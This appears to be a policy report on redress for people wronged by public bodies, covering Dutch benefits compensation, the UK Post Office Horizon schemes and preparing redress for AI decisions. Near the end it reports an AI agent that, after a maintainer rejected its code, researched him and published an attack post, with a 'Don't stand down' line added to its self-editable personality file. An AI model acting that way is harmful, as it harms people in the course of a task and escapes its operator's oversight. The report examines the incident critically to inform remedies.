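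Frequent changes to the system had also caused delay, because some parents held back their claims in case a better route was introduced. Palmen promised in March that the routes would not change again. At that point everyone had to start with the standard amounts, but by July she had decided to let parents go straight to an individual calculation. That is fairer to people with large losses, but it may encourage others to delay their claims in the hope of better terms.

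### Missing the end of 2027

By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for extra damages, and the ministry expected the total to reach about 26,000. About 2,300 had signed up with MijnHerstel, which had handled just over 500 claims and produced about 75 signed settlements. SGH had about 7,250 claims in progress. Palmen aimed to compensate every parent by the end of 2027.

Parents had been going to court to get faster decisions. A Dutch court can order an agency to decide a late case by a certain date and to pay the claimant a penalty if it doesn't. By the end of 2025, courts had set the recovery agency 17,937 such deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them, or nearly four in five. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. It also ruled on the length of new deadlines and the role of independent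 advice in formal decisions. Palmen accepted that the system could not cope with the numbers and had therefore not complied with the law.

A penalty can speed up an agency that is delaying unnecessarily. It does much less when the agency has too few staff, and here the money came from the public budget anyway. Other parents may even have waited longer, if staff put cases with court deadlines ahead of theirs.

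The autumn progress report went to parliament on 18 September. Its cover letter, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), describes MijnHerstel as speeding up. But four in five parents were choosing SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 to clear about 10,000 claims between October 2026 and the end of 2027. At 300 a month, the same claims would take until the middle of 2029.

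MijnHerstel could make an offer within about a month, while SGH took three times as long. SGH also had a waiting list in some regions. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a newspaper report of a 180-day wait before SGH started on a claim. Parents still preferred SGH, perhaps because many did not want to enter their losses on a website run by the government that had accused them. Designers of a scheme should expect some people to choose a slower route for that reason, and should staff it accordingly.

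In 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), Palmen repeated on 12 October that the 2027 target was at risk, partly because of slow progress on objections to the full reviews. By then the target had become easier to meet, since it only required making every parent an offer by the end of 2027, and some parents will reject theirs. The government still expected to miss it, and Palmen put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). One MP suggested handling the simpler cases first. This would help the most people quickly, but families with the most complicated losses would wait even longer, so they should at least get interim payments.

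### Did 20,000 parents receive money by mistake?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved in the work and on internal emails and memos.

The dispute is about letters in which the tax authority asked parents questions. It sometimes stopped a parent's benefit because, according to its files, the parent had not answered. This was unfair if it had never sent the letter. When the recovery began, officials could find copies only of letters sent from 2017 onwards. They assumed that the earlier records were incomplete, so they accepted a parent's word that no letter had come if they could find no copy.

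The benefits service had a record of many of these letters and was still using it in its daily work. NRC's sources said that officials had warned about this from the beginning and that senior people had blocked the record's use. NL Times reports that the government's auditors later examined the record and found no reason to doubt its accuracy. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites NRC as reporting that ignoring the warnings had delayed help for the real victims.

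Palmen called NRC's account "incorrect and incomplete". She argued that the record shows that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Some parents had handed in papers at an office, where staff did not always process them properly. Officials also stopped looking once they had found one sign of unfair treatment, so a parent whose letter turns up may still have been a victim for another reason. She said that only redoing all the reviews would establish how many parents were not victims, and she refused to do that because it would upset parents and delay the rest of the work.

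She is right that a posted letter doesn't settle an individual case, and NRC's figure is uncertain for the same reason. But officials could estimate the total number of mistaken payments without redoing every review. They could promise that nobody would lose any money, then review a random sample of 1,000 parents again. The estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points, or 1,400 parents.

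If NRC is right, the mistaken payments came to at least 20,000 × €30,000 = €600 million. But refusing everyone who relied on a missing letter would have denied compensation to real victims. Suppose 22,000 parents relied on one and 2,000 of them were telling the truth. By believing them all, the government would have spent €300,000 in mistaken payments for each real victim it protected. Some people would think that worth it, since the state had already ruined these families once. I think it is too much if officials have evidence that could separate the two groups and don't look at it.

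Besides the money, these cases took up officials' time while other parents waited. The real victims also have to live with headlines saying that nearly half of the people compensated did not deserve it, and some of their neighbours will suspect that they did not either.

The policy was reasonable in 2020, when officials believed the record didn't exist. It became harder to defend in the summer of 2024, when the ministry says it first received concrete information about the record. About 19,000 full reviews were still unfinished at the end of that August. Palmen sensibly asked the auditors to check the record before anyone used it, but their report didn't reach parliament until February 2026, when almost all the reviews were complete. Officials could have checked the record sooner and used it in the remaining cases, while giving each parent a chance to explain.

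Parents who have already received the money should keep it, as Palmen has decided. Most of them presumably answered honestly under the rules they were given, and many will have spent the money. Demanding large repayments from them would look much like the original scandal. The law still allows the government to recover money from people who deliberately gave false information.

### Who should have to prove what

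An organisation should normally bear the burden of proof on anything its own records ought to show. If an agency accuses someone of ignoring a letter, it should be able to show that it sent one. Otherwise it would benefit from keeping poor files. The Dutch experience suggests that the agency should also search properly, including in the systems its staff use every day, before it treats a record as missing.

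Claimants can more easily show what happened to them afterwards. They usually know when they lost a job or a home, and can often produce a letter or name someone who remembers it. In the Dutch standard routes, a parent only has to make it plausible that the event took place, sometimes with just an explanation and sometimes with supporting papers.

The hardest part is showing that the wrong decision caused the loss. The Dutch standard routes normally presume it did. The presumption does not apply automatically to parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year for only one or two years, or whose problem the authority fixed quickly. These parents can still get the presumption if the authority stopped their benefit while their child was in childcare, if it did not restore the benefit for at least 12 months, or if they were living at or below subsistence level. Otherwise they have to explain why a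 small repayment did so much damage.

That seems a sensible compromise. A well-paid family is unlikely to lose its home over a demand for €1,500, but a family with no savings easily could. Any cut-off will treat some similar people differently, and the exceptions make this one less strict.

In the individual calculation, parents have to show both that the benefit decision caused the loss and how much they lost. Asking for more evidence is reasonable when the sums are larger. But if a shopkeeper whose business failed in 2012 no longer has her accounts, the ministry should look for her old tax returns first. If nobody has the figures, the ministry could use average profits for that kind of business, much as the standard routes use an average for wages.

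### Protecting payments from tax and benefit rules

A payment can do little good if the government takes it back through taxes or reduced benefits. Many people on benefits lose them when their income or savings rise, and a lump sum can be counted as either. Australia made exemptions in 2026 so that Robodebt compensation would not count against people under its tax and benefit rules.

Suppose the government had instead treated the average payment from the second settlement, about A$3,500, as income and averaged it over a year, the same method that had produced the false debts. The payment would have come to about A$135 a fortnight. Under the simplified benefit rules in the earlier Robodebt example, the claimant would have lost about A$450 in benefits, offsetting part of the compensation.

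The Dutch tax authority does not count the compensation as taxable wealth, but other countries don't have to follow that rule. A support team working for the Dutch government helps about 1,700 affected parents in 45 countries, some of whom may lose benefits or owe wealth tax where they live because of the payment. In the UK, savings above £16,000 normally rule out Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and €30,000 is well over that limit. Foreign creditors also don't have to observe the one-year pause on collecting debts, though Belgium's government has agreed to one.

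Palmen considers it unrealistic to negotiate tax and benefit exemptions with all 45 countries, and adds that some of them may not count the money as income or wealth anyway. But agreements with just Belgium, Curaçao, the UK, Germany and Turkey would cover almost 88% of the parents, half of whom live in Belgium. Where a government refuses, the Netherlands could repay what a parent loses in tax or benefits because of the compensation.

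Parents abroad also depend more on practical help. In July 2026 the government published rules, covering about 280 people in Curaçao, on what the support team can pay for, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *New Support Rules Clarify Assistance for Curaçao Victims of Dutch Benefits Scandal*. A bill sent to parliament in October would give parents abroad the same conditions and time limits for this help as parents in the Netherlands, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026). Those in the Caribbean would have until 1 September 2027 to ask for it, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Victims of Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal Face 2027 Deadline*. At the current pace, some of them will not have an offer for their extra damages by then. A parent who later finds out that the payment has ended her benefits could miss the deadline for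 help with this, so the deadline should run from the date of the payment.

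## Running a compensation scheme for thousands of people

A good compensation formula does not help people who never hear about the scheme or give up halfway through the form. Britain's schemes for postmasters show how much depends on administration, because the government has run several at once, changed them repeatedly and published monthly figures.

### How one fault led to several schemes

Horizon calculated how much cash each Post Office branch should hold, and the postmaster compared that figure with the money in the safe. If a fault made Horizon record an £8,000 cash delivery twice, the branch would appear to be £8,000 short. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office relied on such figures when it wrongly held many thousands of people responsible for losses.

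The schemes were set up one at a time. The 555 postmasters who had sued settled in December 2019, and the Post Office opened a scheme for people who had not sued. Legal and funding costs had used up most of the settlement, so the government later created a scheme for the 555 too. People with quashed convictions got separate schemes, one after the courts began overturning convictions and another after Parliament quashed the rest.

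| Scheme | Who could claim | Who ran it | Open to claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People wrongly held liable for shortfalls who had not sued and had no conviction | Post Office | From May 2020 to January 2026, with a break |
| Group Litigation Order Scheme | 492 of the 555 who sued, all without Horizon convictions | Business department | From March 2023 to July 2026 |
| Overturned Convictions Scheme | People cleared by the courts, or prosecuted but not convicted | Post Office | From July 2021 to June 2025 |
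| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People cleared by Parliament and, since June 2025, by the courts | Business department | From July 2024 |

Since April 2025 the business department has also heard appeals from the Shortfall Scheme. A separate scheme covers Capture, software that some branches used before Horizon. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government gave wrongly prosecuted postmasters until summer 2027 to apply and announced an investigation into other pre-Horizon software.

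### What sped up the payments

By 31 July 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 people, according to the monthly totals in the business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

| End of month | Total paid | Average per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | £1,176 million | |
| October 2025 | £1,273 million | £49 million |
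| January 2026 | £1,444 million | £57 million |
| April 2026 | £1,560 million | £39 million |
| July 2026 | £1,666 million | £35 million |

Payments had been even faster before that. In *Response from Min McDougall to Victims Commissioner*, McDougall (2025), the minister responsible, wrote that the total paid had grown fivefold under the current government, to over £1.2 billion. If he was counting from July 2024, when the government took office, the schemes paid about £65 million a month over the next 15 months.

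McDougall attributed much of the rise in payments to the Shortfall Scheme's fixed offer of £75,000. The government had introduced it for the postmasters who sued, and extended it to the Shortfall Scheme in March 2024. Fixed sums, and top-ups for people who had settled for less, account for about £824 million of the £1,026 million the Shortfall Scheme has paid. A popular television drama about the scandal in January 2024 also brought in claims, so the fixed offer may not explain all of the rise. But without the offer, the Post Office would have had to assess more than 9,300 extra claims individually.

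The slowdown in 2026 probably happened partly because many simple claims had already gone through and a rush of applications before the January deadline had left the Post Office with a backlog of eligibility checks. At the end of July, 1,326 Shortfall claims were awaiting assessment and another 1,023 claimants had not accepted their offers. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs wanted the scheme finished by December. Across the main schemes, the share of claims settled rose only from about 85% at the end of July to 87% in late October. At that pace, some people would still be waiting well into 2027.

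Running the schemes had cost £126.1 million in legal fees by 30 June 2026 (including £1.1 million for Capture), about 8% of the compensation paid, according to the department's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). Of the two schemes for quashed convictions, the one the Post Office ran had legal costs equal to 26% of payments, compared with 1% for the department's. The department's scheme had a fixed offer from the start, which may explain much of the gap.

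### What auditors found across seven schemes

The National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) compared the four Horizon schemes with three others. The Windrush scheme is for people, many of them from the Caribbean, who lost jobs, homes or services because they could not prove they were living in Britain legally. One of the other two is for LGBT veterans harmed by the armed forces' former ban on homosexuality, and the other is for people harmed by infected blood from the health service. The seven schemes had paid about £3.5 billion by February 2026 and might pay another £11.4 billion. They share the same administrative problems, even though most of the harms had nothing to do with computers.

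The Post Office expected a few hundred claims to the Shortfall Scheme. It had received 2,417 by the original deadline, and the total has since reached 14,609. *The Horizon Shortfall Scheme*, from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, notes that nobody has fully explained the estimate. The Post Office's records of money it had demanded from postmasters would have been a better basis for it.

The auditors found that contacting postmasters directly increased claims. Even so, The Guardian reported in July 2025 that only 21% of recipients had responded to more than 18,500 letters. The Windrush scheme had the opposite problem to the Shortfall Scheme, with claims falling in its first year from around 200 a month to fewer than 50. This was partly because some people feared that contacting the Home Office would lead to immigration enforcement, while others thought the payments were too small to be worth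 the effort. An advertising campaign made little difference, and claims rose substantially only after the Home Office announced higher payments.

**Deadlines.** Three of the seven schemes stayed open longer than planned. If the Post Office had kept to its first deadline, it would have excluded 12,192 eligible claims, or five in six. But deadlines also prompt people to act, as the rush in January showed. A deadline works best if the organisation sets it after claims have slowed and it has written to everyone it can find, and if it makes an exception for people who had a good reason to miss it. The LGBT veterans' scheme is due to close on 12 December 2026. Defence officials told MPs that they had no contingency plan for late claims and that extending the scheme would require legislation.

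The government pays for full legal support in the infected blood scheme and in the two Horizon schemes that the business department runs. Support in the Shortfall and Windrush schemes is more limited. The Home Office says it left lawyers out of the Windrush scheme to avoid a confrontational process. However, the auditors heard that officials had rejected some claims, then paid them after a solicitor resubmitted them.

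The Public Accounts Committee's *Government compensation schemes* (2026), a report by MPs who scrutinise public spending, includes evidence that awards of around £11,000 can rise to about £80,000 with a lawyer. Part of that gap may be because people with larger claims are more likely to find a lawyer. Lawyers can also slow a scheme down. Sir Alan Bates, who led the postmasters' campaign, told the committee that the Horizon schemes had "got bogged down in lawyers".

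The Horizon inquiry wanted every Shortfall claimant to have free legal advice before choosing between the fixed sum and an assessment. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) "broadly accepts" this, but offers the advice only to people seeking permission to appeal after taking the fixed sum. The department argued that lawyers could not handle so many clients before the scheme closed. That was probably true, but someone who doesn't know that her claim was worth more has no reason to appeal. The department also set up a service to explain the options, which is a reasonable substitute for legal advice when a claim is straightforward.

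Most of the schemes make interim payments. Windrush pays £10,000 once a claimant has shown relevant harm, and Capture pays the same amount once officials confirm a claimant's eligibility. A Shortfall claimant who disputes an offer can receive up to 100% of it while the dispute is resolved, according to Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme*. This removes much of the pressure to accept a low offer.

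In July 2024 the Home Office began giving each Windrush claimant one caseworker for the whole claim. The National Audit Office reports that this reduced delays and built trust. Eligible claims took an average of five months in 2025, down from 14 in 2020, but the Home Office had also hired about 20 more caseworkers and merged two stages of the process. Claimants still wanted to know how long they would wait. The LGBT veterans' scheme has an app that shows progress, while Capture claimants tend to prefer letters.

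**Appeals.** Windrush claimants can ask for a review by a senior official and then by an independent adjudicator. By January 2026, they had sought the first review in 28% of claims and the second in 9%. Appealing is less risky for postmasters than it used to be. If an independent panel values a claim below the department's last offer, the claimant keeps the higher figure. Shortfall claimants who choose an assessment also have three months after their first assessed offer to go back to the £75,000. Dutch parents who ask for an individual calculation have no such protection.

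All seven schemes check people's identities. The business department accepts a higher risk of fraud and incorrect payments with fixed sums because they get money to people sooner. The figures support that choice. If 2% of the Shortfall Scheme's 9,300 fixed-sum payments went to people who were owed nothing, the loss would be about £14 million, compared with the £90.6 million the scheme has spent on legal costs.

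The Windrush compensation scheme at first required claimants to prove some losses beyond reasonable doubt. The Home Office lowered the standard in October 2020, so claimants now need only show that a loss was more likely than not. The Home Office also gets employment and tax records from other departments. For postmasters with missing records, the government is setting up a separate process, announced in *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters*.

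The Windrush scheme has no formal targets. The business department aims to make 90% of first offers within 40 working days of receiving a complete claim, and by July 2026 it had managed 88% in the Group Litigation Order Scheme and 93.8% in the Convictions Redress Scheme. But a fully assessed claim in the Group Litigation Order Scheme took 521 working days on average, and only about 147 of those came after the claim was complete. Claimants and their lawyers account for some of the earlier time, but much of it may be spent getting records and expert reports that the scheme requires. A scheme should publish both the total time and the time from receiving a complete claim.

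### Whether the organisation that caused the harm should run the scheme

If Ruth's agency ran its own compensation scheme, she would have to send her counsellor's notes to the people who had called her a fraudster, and she might decide not to apply. Only one of the seven schemes, the one for infected blood, is run independently of the organisation responsible for the harm.

Money, as well as distrust, is a reason to want a scheme run independently of the organisation at fault. The Public Accounts Committee found that the Post Office could not afford the claims it had received by its first deadline, so it paused processing them. Even an honest organisation will find it hard to value a claim generously when the total could bankrupt it. The business department now says that letting the Post Office run the Shortfall Scheme was a mistake.

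The Home Office disagrees, on balance, because it thinks the body that caused the harm should be responsible for putting it right. That body has the records and may learn from reading the claims, but it can pay, apologise and hand over its files without deciding how much each person deserves.

Claimants can be very unhappy with an independent scheme too. The committee surveyed 572 people with experience of government schemes, and 76% found the claims process distressing or retraumatising. Most respondents had applied to the infected blood scheme, which is independent. Victims' organisations passed the survey on to their members, so the answers may not represent all claimants.

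Setting up a new body also takes time. The government announced the infected blood scheme in May 2024. The scheme took its first claims that October, in a pilot that lasted about a year, and other people could not register until October 2025. By January 2026, fewer than half of the infected people had claimed, even by the lowest estimate of their number. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because the infections go back decades and the scheme may have tens of thousands of claimants.

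A compromise is to let the organisation handle the paperwork while independent people decide the amounts. The Shortfall Scheme has an independent panel, and the department says no first offer has been lower than the panel recommended. Since the inquiry reported, the rules have also forbidden lower first offers. The panel protects people who have applied, but it doesn't help someone who throws away every letter from the Post Office. For a small group who urgently need money, starting quickly with an independent panel is probably better than waiting for a new independent body. If the government already had such a body, it would not have to choose between the two.

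### The proposal for a permanent body

In July 2025 the Horizon inquiry recommended that the government set up a standing public body to "devise, administer and deliver" compensation schemes for people wronged by public bodies. The National Audit Office had made a similar recommendation a year earlier. The body would keep trained staff and working systems between scandals, so that each new scheme would not have to start from nothing.

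In its October 2025 reply, the government "acknowledged" this recommendation, though it had accepted nearly all the others. It saw clear advantages in the idea but wanted to study whether it was feasible. It set up a group of ministers and promised a substantive statement by summer 2026.

No statement had appeared by 9 September, when the Public Accounts Committee called for an independent body to design and run future schemes. Its chair described victims' struggles with compensation as "the scandal that follows the scandal" (*System failure in govt compensation schemes*, 2026). The government's response was due by 9 November, according to the committee's list of inquiries. The government does not appear to have announced a decision since.

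Someone infected by a blood transfusion and someone falsely accused of theft need different payments, but both need identity checks, a caseworker, an appeal and someone to request their tax records. A permanent body could provide all of these and work out the payments with each group of victims. This could address the concern of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments, that a single body could not tailor schemes to different groups. The body would also need legal power to obtain files from the organisation at fault, or it would depend on that organisation's cooperation.

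### Repair beyond money

In the November 2026 National Audit Office article *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails*, the heads of the audit office and the public service ombudsman wrote that people may need an apology, practical help or their former status back, as well as compensation.

Some bankrupt postmasters need a court to annul the bankruptcy order, because cancelling the false debt doesn't remove the order. Courts in England and Wales can annul an order that should never have been made, and the law then largely treats the person as if they had never been bankrupt. It is better to annul the order before paying compensation, because money for earlier financial losses may otherwise go to the trustee who collects assets for the creditors. The Shortfall Scheme pays bankruptcy costs directly related to shortfalls. The monthly compensation figures don't include annulments,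 so they don't show how many postmasters still need one.

The inquiry also proposed payments for close relatives who had suffered serious consequences themselves. The department accepted this in principle, but committed only to a narrower scheme for relatives who had suffered personal injury, including mental injury. A daughter who became clinically depressed could qualify, but one who gave up university to work in the family's failing shop might not. Requiring proof of injury makes claims easier to verify, but people who were children at the time must find medical evidence from twenty years ago. The Dutch payments to children avoid this problem because they depend only on the child's age and the parent's recognition as a victim.

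Restorative meetings began in Belfast in September 2025, and more are planned in Glasgow, Cardiff and London. Trained facilitators run them for the department, the Post Office and Fujitsu, and postmasters' views are supposed to shape the full programme. In June 2026 MPs were still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment to support postmasters. Some postmasters may find it hard to accept an apology from Fujitsu until it pays.

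### How an outsider can spot a failing scheme

The number of claims as a share of everyone thought to be eligible is a better guide to how many people a scheme has missed than the total it has paid. The Convictions Redress Scheme had settled 94% of its full claims by July 2026, but it had received only 535 claims, and the department had estimated that about 700 people were eligible. If a scheme publishes no such estimate, or its first one proves badly wrong, its administrators may not know whom to look for.

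Averages can hide very long waits. The Shortfall Scheme took more than a year to pay each of 2,049 claims, about a fifth of those it had paid by the time the auditors reported. The slowest took 1,395 working days, more than five years. Officials say that some claimants ask to pause because the process upsets them. A scheme could list those cases separately, so that nobody mistakes the pauses for neglect or uses them to excuse neglect in other cases.

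A high refusal rate is another warning sign. Of the 9,224 Windrush claims concluded by January 2026, 5,203 ended with no payment even though the claimant met the eligibility criteria. The Home Office says many of these claimants had suffered no loss that the scheme covers. If that is true, it has explained the scheme badly; otherwise, it is turning away people it harmed. The Windrush Commissioner plans to review a sample of these decisions, which should help show which explanation is right.

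It is also a bad sign if people who settled early turn out to have received too little. The Post Office's first group of Shortfall claimants received final settlements averaging about £36,000. It has since made 1,657 payments to bring people in that group up to £75,000. The top-ups suggest that the early offers were a poor guide to what the government would later consider fair, but they do not prove that each original offer was wrong, because the new sum is the same for everyone.

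Spending on lawyers can show how adversarial a scheme has become. By June 2026, the Shortfall Scheme had spent £90.6 million on its own legal costs and £8.1 million on claimants' lawyers and experts. The Group Litigation Order Scheme had spent £11.2 million on its own legal costs and £19.1 million on claimants' lawyers and experts. The comparison is rough because the Shortfall Scheme handled far more claims, many of them too simple to need a lawyer. Even so, it should have to explain why it spent about eleven times as much on its own side as on claimants'.

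An outsider can also ask to see the letters. In December 2023 the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, which advises the government on these schemes, complained that the Post Office was marking letters "without prejudice", a legal phrase that generally stops people from using a settlement offer as evidence in court. One of the letters refused to pay anything, so it contained no offer to protect. The board had heard that the phrase frightened some claimants and feared it would discourage them from seeking advice.

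## Preparing redress for more capable AI systems

The agency in Ruth's case needed several steps to turn a flag into a penalty, a seized tax refund and an order to her employer. An AI agent, a system that carries out actions without a person approving each one, could take all those steps within an hour. More capable systems may make fewer mistakes per decision, but organisations will also use them for many more decisions and will have less time to catch an error before it spreads.

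### Small error rates and large numbers

A more accurate system can still wrong more people if it makes more decisions. An older system that made a million decisions a year with a 2% error rate would have wronged up to 20,000 people. A newer one that makes 10 million a year with a 0.5% error rate will wrong up to 50,000. If a caseworker needs three hours to correct each error and works 1,600 hours a year, the organisation will need about 94 caseworkers to correct the newer system's errors.

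Repeated checks also increase the risk of a false flag. If a system checks an honest claimant every week, with a 0.1% chance of a false flag each time, she has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag in a year (1 − 0.999⁵²).

AI models can also be less consistent than their test scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

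Some drop is inevitable, because one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole group. The causes matter more for redress, because running the model again may reveal errors on questions it sometimes gets right, but not on questions it always gets wrong. On average, each kind of question accounted for about half of the shortfall. The scores are weak evidence about benefit decisions, because the researchers chose questions that had already defeated at least one model, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about images.

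### When many organisations share a system

Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, but that helps less if both use the same software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten.

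The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if each result had been independent, only about 0.02% of people who applied ten times would have been rejected every time (0.418¹⁰). This comparison is rough, since people who apply ten times may be weaker candidates or choose more selective jobs, but the researchers' analysis also found that more people were rejected every time than chance would predict. They did not establish how many of the rejections were mistakes.

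The company used 42 of its models to screen applicants for more than one employer. It also kept people's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. If an applicant played badly because her phone was faulty, that result could therefore affect her later applications too.

Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm had used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would have got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that biases shared between models lead to unequal rates of exclusion.

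Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overstated. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will remain jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This is a good reply to the claim that shared hiring software must leave more people unemployed. It doesn't apply to fraud flags, because there is no fixed number of fraudsters for agencies to find, so when several agencies use the same faulty program, a false accusation against one person does not spare anyone else.

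They also argue that a single algorithm may make faults easier to find and fix, which would help with redress. The pymetrics models always gave the same result for the same input, so Bommasani and colleagues could calculate how every applicant would have done in every position. A supplier that discovered a fault could use the same method to find everyone affected across all its clients. No single employer could do this, so contracts should require the supplier to run the look-back audit and tell every client the results.

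The audit should also examine each client's decisions separately. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers combined all positions and found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found a significant disadvantage for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test.

### The agent that attacked a software volunteer

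Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent researched him and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026).

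The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted on its own at 75%, that the operator had directed it at 20%, and that a human had written the post at 5%. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers more sceptically to "the alleged AI agent" and argues that people overhype such systems. The available records cannot establish whether the agent acted on its own. The agent could edit the file that defined its personality, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added.

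Shambaugh's main remedy was to publish his own version of events, which he did the same day. He thought it had worked "for now". But he said about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. The agent published an apology but left the attack online, and the operator kept the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, to preserve that account as a public record. The account then went inactive.

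A lawsuit was not a realistic option. Shambaugh told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not consider the post libellous. Even if the post had been libellous, he would have needed court orders against GitHub and then an email provider to find out whom to sue. Robby Starbuck, whose libel case is the subject of Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), at least knew that Google ran the system.

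Shambaugh got a much better response to a second error. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and published quotations from him that an AI tool had invented. Within two days it had retracted the article and called the fabrication "a serious failure of our standards" (Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026)). It later dismissed the reporter, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). But some readers concluded from the retraction that the story about the agent was false, so Shambaugh asked the site to state the specific reason for the retraction more clearly.

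He wants rules that would identify AI agents, make their operators traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce this. People can run these agents on their own computers with free software, so a careless or malicious operator could ignore a registration rule. The website that publishes the agent's output is easier to regulate. It could require a verified contact for every automated account, and hide an accusation against a private person while it investigates. The drawbacks are that the website would temporarily hide some true accusations, and people who need anonymity might have to identify themselves to it.

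### What to build before deployment

Most useful preparations are ordinary record-keeping and payment controls. Each has a cost, and each leaves some harms untouched.

| Measure | Main cost | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Security and privacy risks | Facts that nobody recorded |
| List of everyone who received an output | Staff must send all disclosures through one system | Gossip, screenshots and onward copies |
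| Reversible actions | Some guilty people keep money for longer | An arrest, a dismissal or a published accusation |
| Delay before severe steps | Late or lost repayments | People who never learn of the decision |
| Automatic correction notices | A shared format and staff to chase failures | Recipients who ignore them, and people's memories |
| Reserve or insurance | Idle money or premiums | Losses that nobody can trace or prove |

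The log should include the agent's instructions and every action it took, as well as the records needed for a look-back audit. The organisation should keep the log where the agent cannot change it. At 100 kilobytes per decision, 10 million decisions would take up one terabyte, which costs a few hundred dollars a year to store. It costs more to protect a file about millions of people, most of whom will never need redress.

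Many AI agents keep notes about people in ordinary text files. Errors in these files are far easier to correct than errors in a model's weights, because removing information from weights is unreliable. But the organisation needs another kind of log to trace which notes repeat an error and which later decisions relied on them.

The cost of a delay is easier to estimate. If an agency flagged 200,000 people for debts averaging $600, and 50,000 of the flags were wrong, waiting 30 days before collecting would hold up $90 million in valid debts. At 5% interest, the delay would cost about $370,000. If 1% of the valid debt also became uncollectable, the total would be about $1.27 million, or $25 for each person wrongly flagged, compared with Ruth's remaining losses of $20,000 in the earlier example.

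Ruth's notice went to an old address, so a delay alone would not have helped her. The agency should resume collection only after she replies, or after staff have read her file and tried to reach her in other ways. Where waiting is dangerous, a smaller action may be enough. A bank that suspects a scam can hold one transfer without closing the customer's account or reporting her to a fraud register.

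The last row of the table is the most expensive. If 45,000 of the 50,000 people lose $200 each and the other 5,000 lose $10,000 each, the agency owes $59 million. That is $5.90 for each of the 10 million decisions, and managers should see this figure before they approve the system. The agency should keep the money in a separate fund, since the Post Office could not afford the early claims against it.

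Insurance spreads the risk, but insurers do best when claims are independent of each other. One software fault can produce thousands of claims at once, so insurers may set a low limit on payments or refuse to cover such faults. Shambaugh also told Weiss that insurers will find it hard to price the risk until it is clear who is legally responsible.

### AI as reviewer and advocate

The same technology could speed up repair. An AI system could read old files that would take staff years to review, help someone like Ruth write an appeal, or apply a compensation formula to her pay records.

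The main danger is that an AI reviewer repeats the first system's mistake. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of errors when it has accurate information, so that it would clear 45,000 of 50,000 people wrongly flagged. If 20,000 of those flags come from wrong entries in the files, and the reviewer reads the same files, it might clear only 27,000. The other 23,000 would then have two decisions against them, and a caseworker may treat the second as independent confirmation.

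Switching to another company's model may not help. In one group of questions from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. People and models tended to struggle with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while models had more trouble counting objects. A review by a person and a model may therefore catch more errors than a review by two models, provided the person reads the file before seeing the model's answer. The reviewer also needs fresh evidence, such as pay slips or the employer's pay dates.

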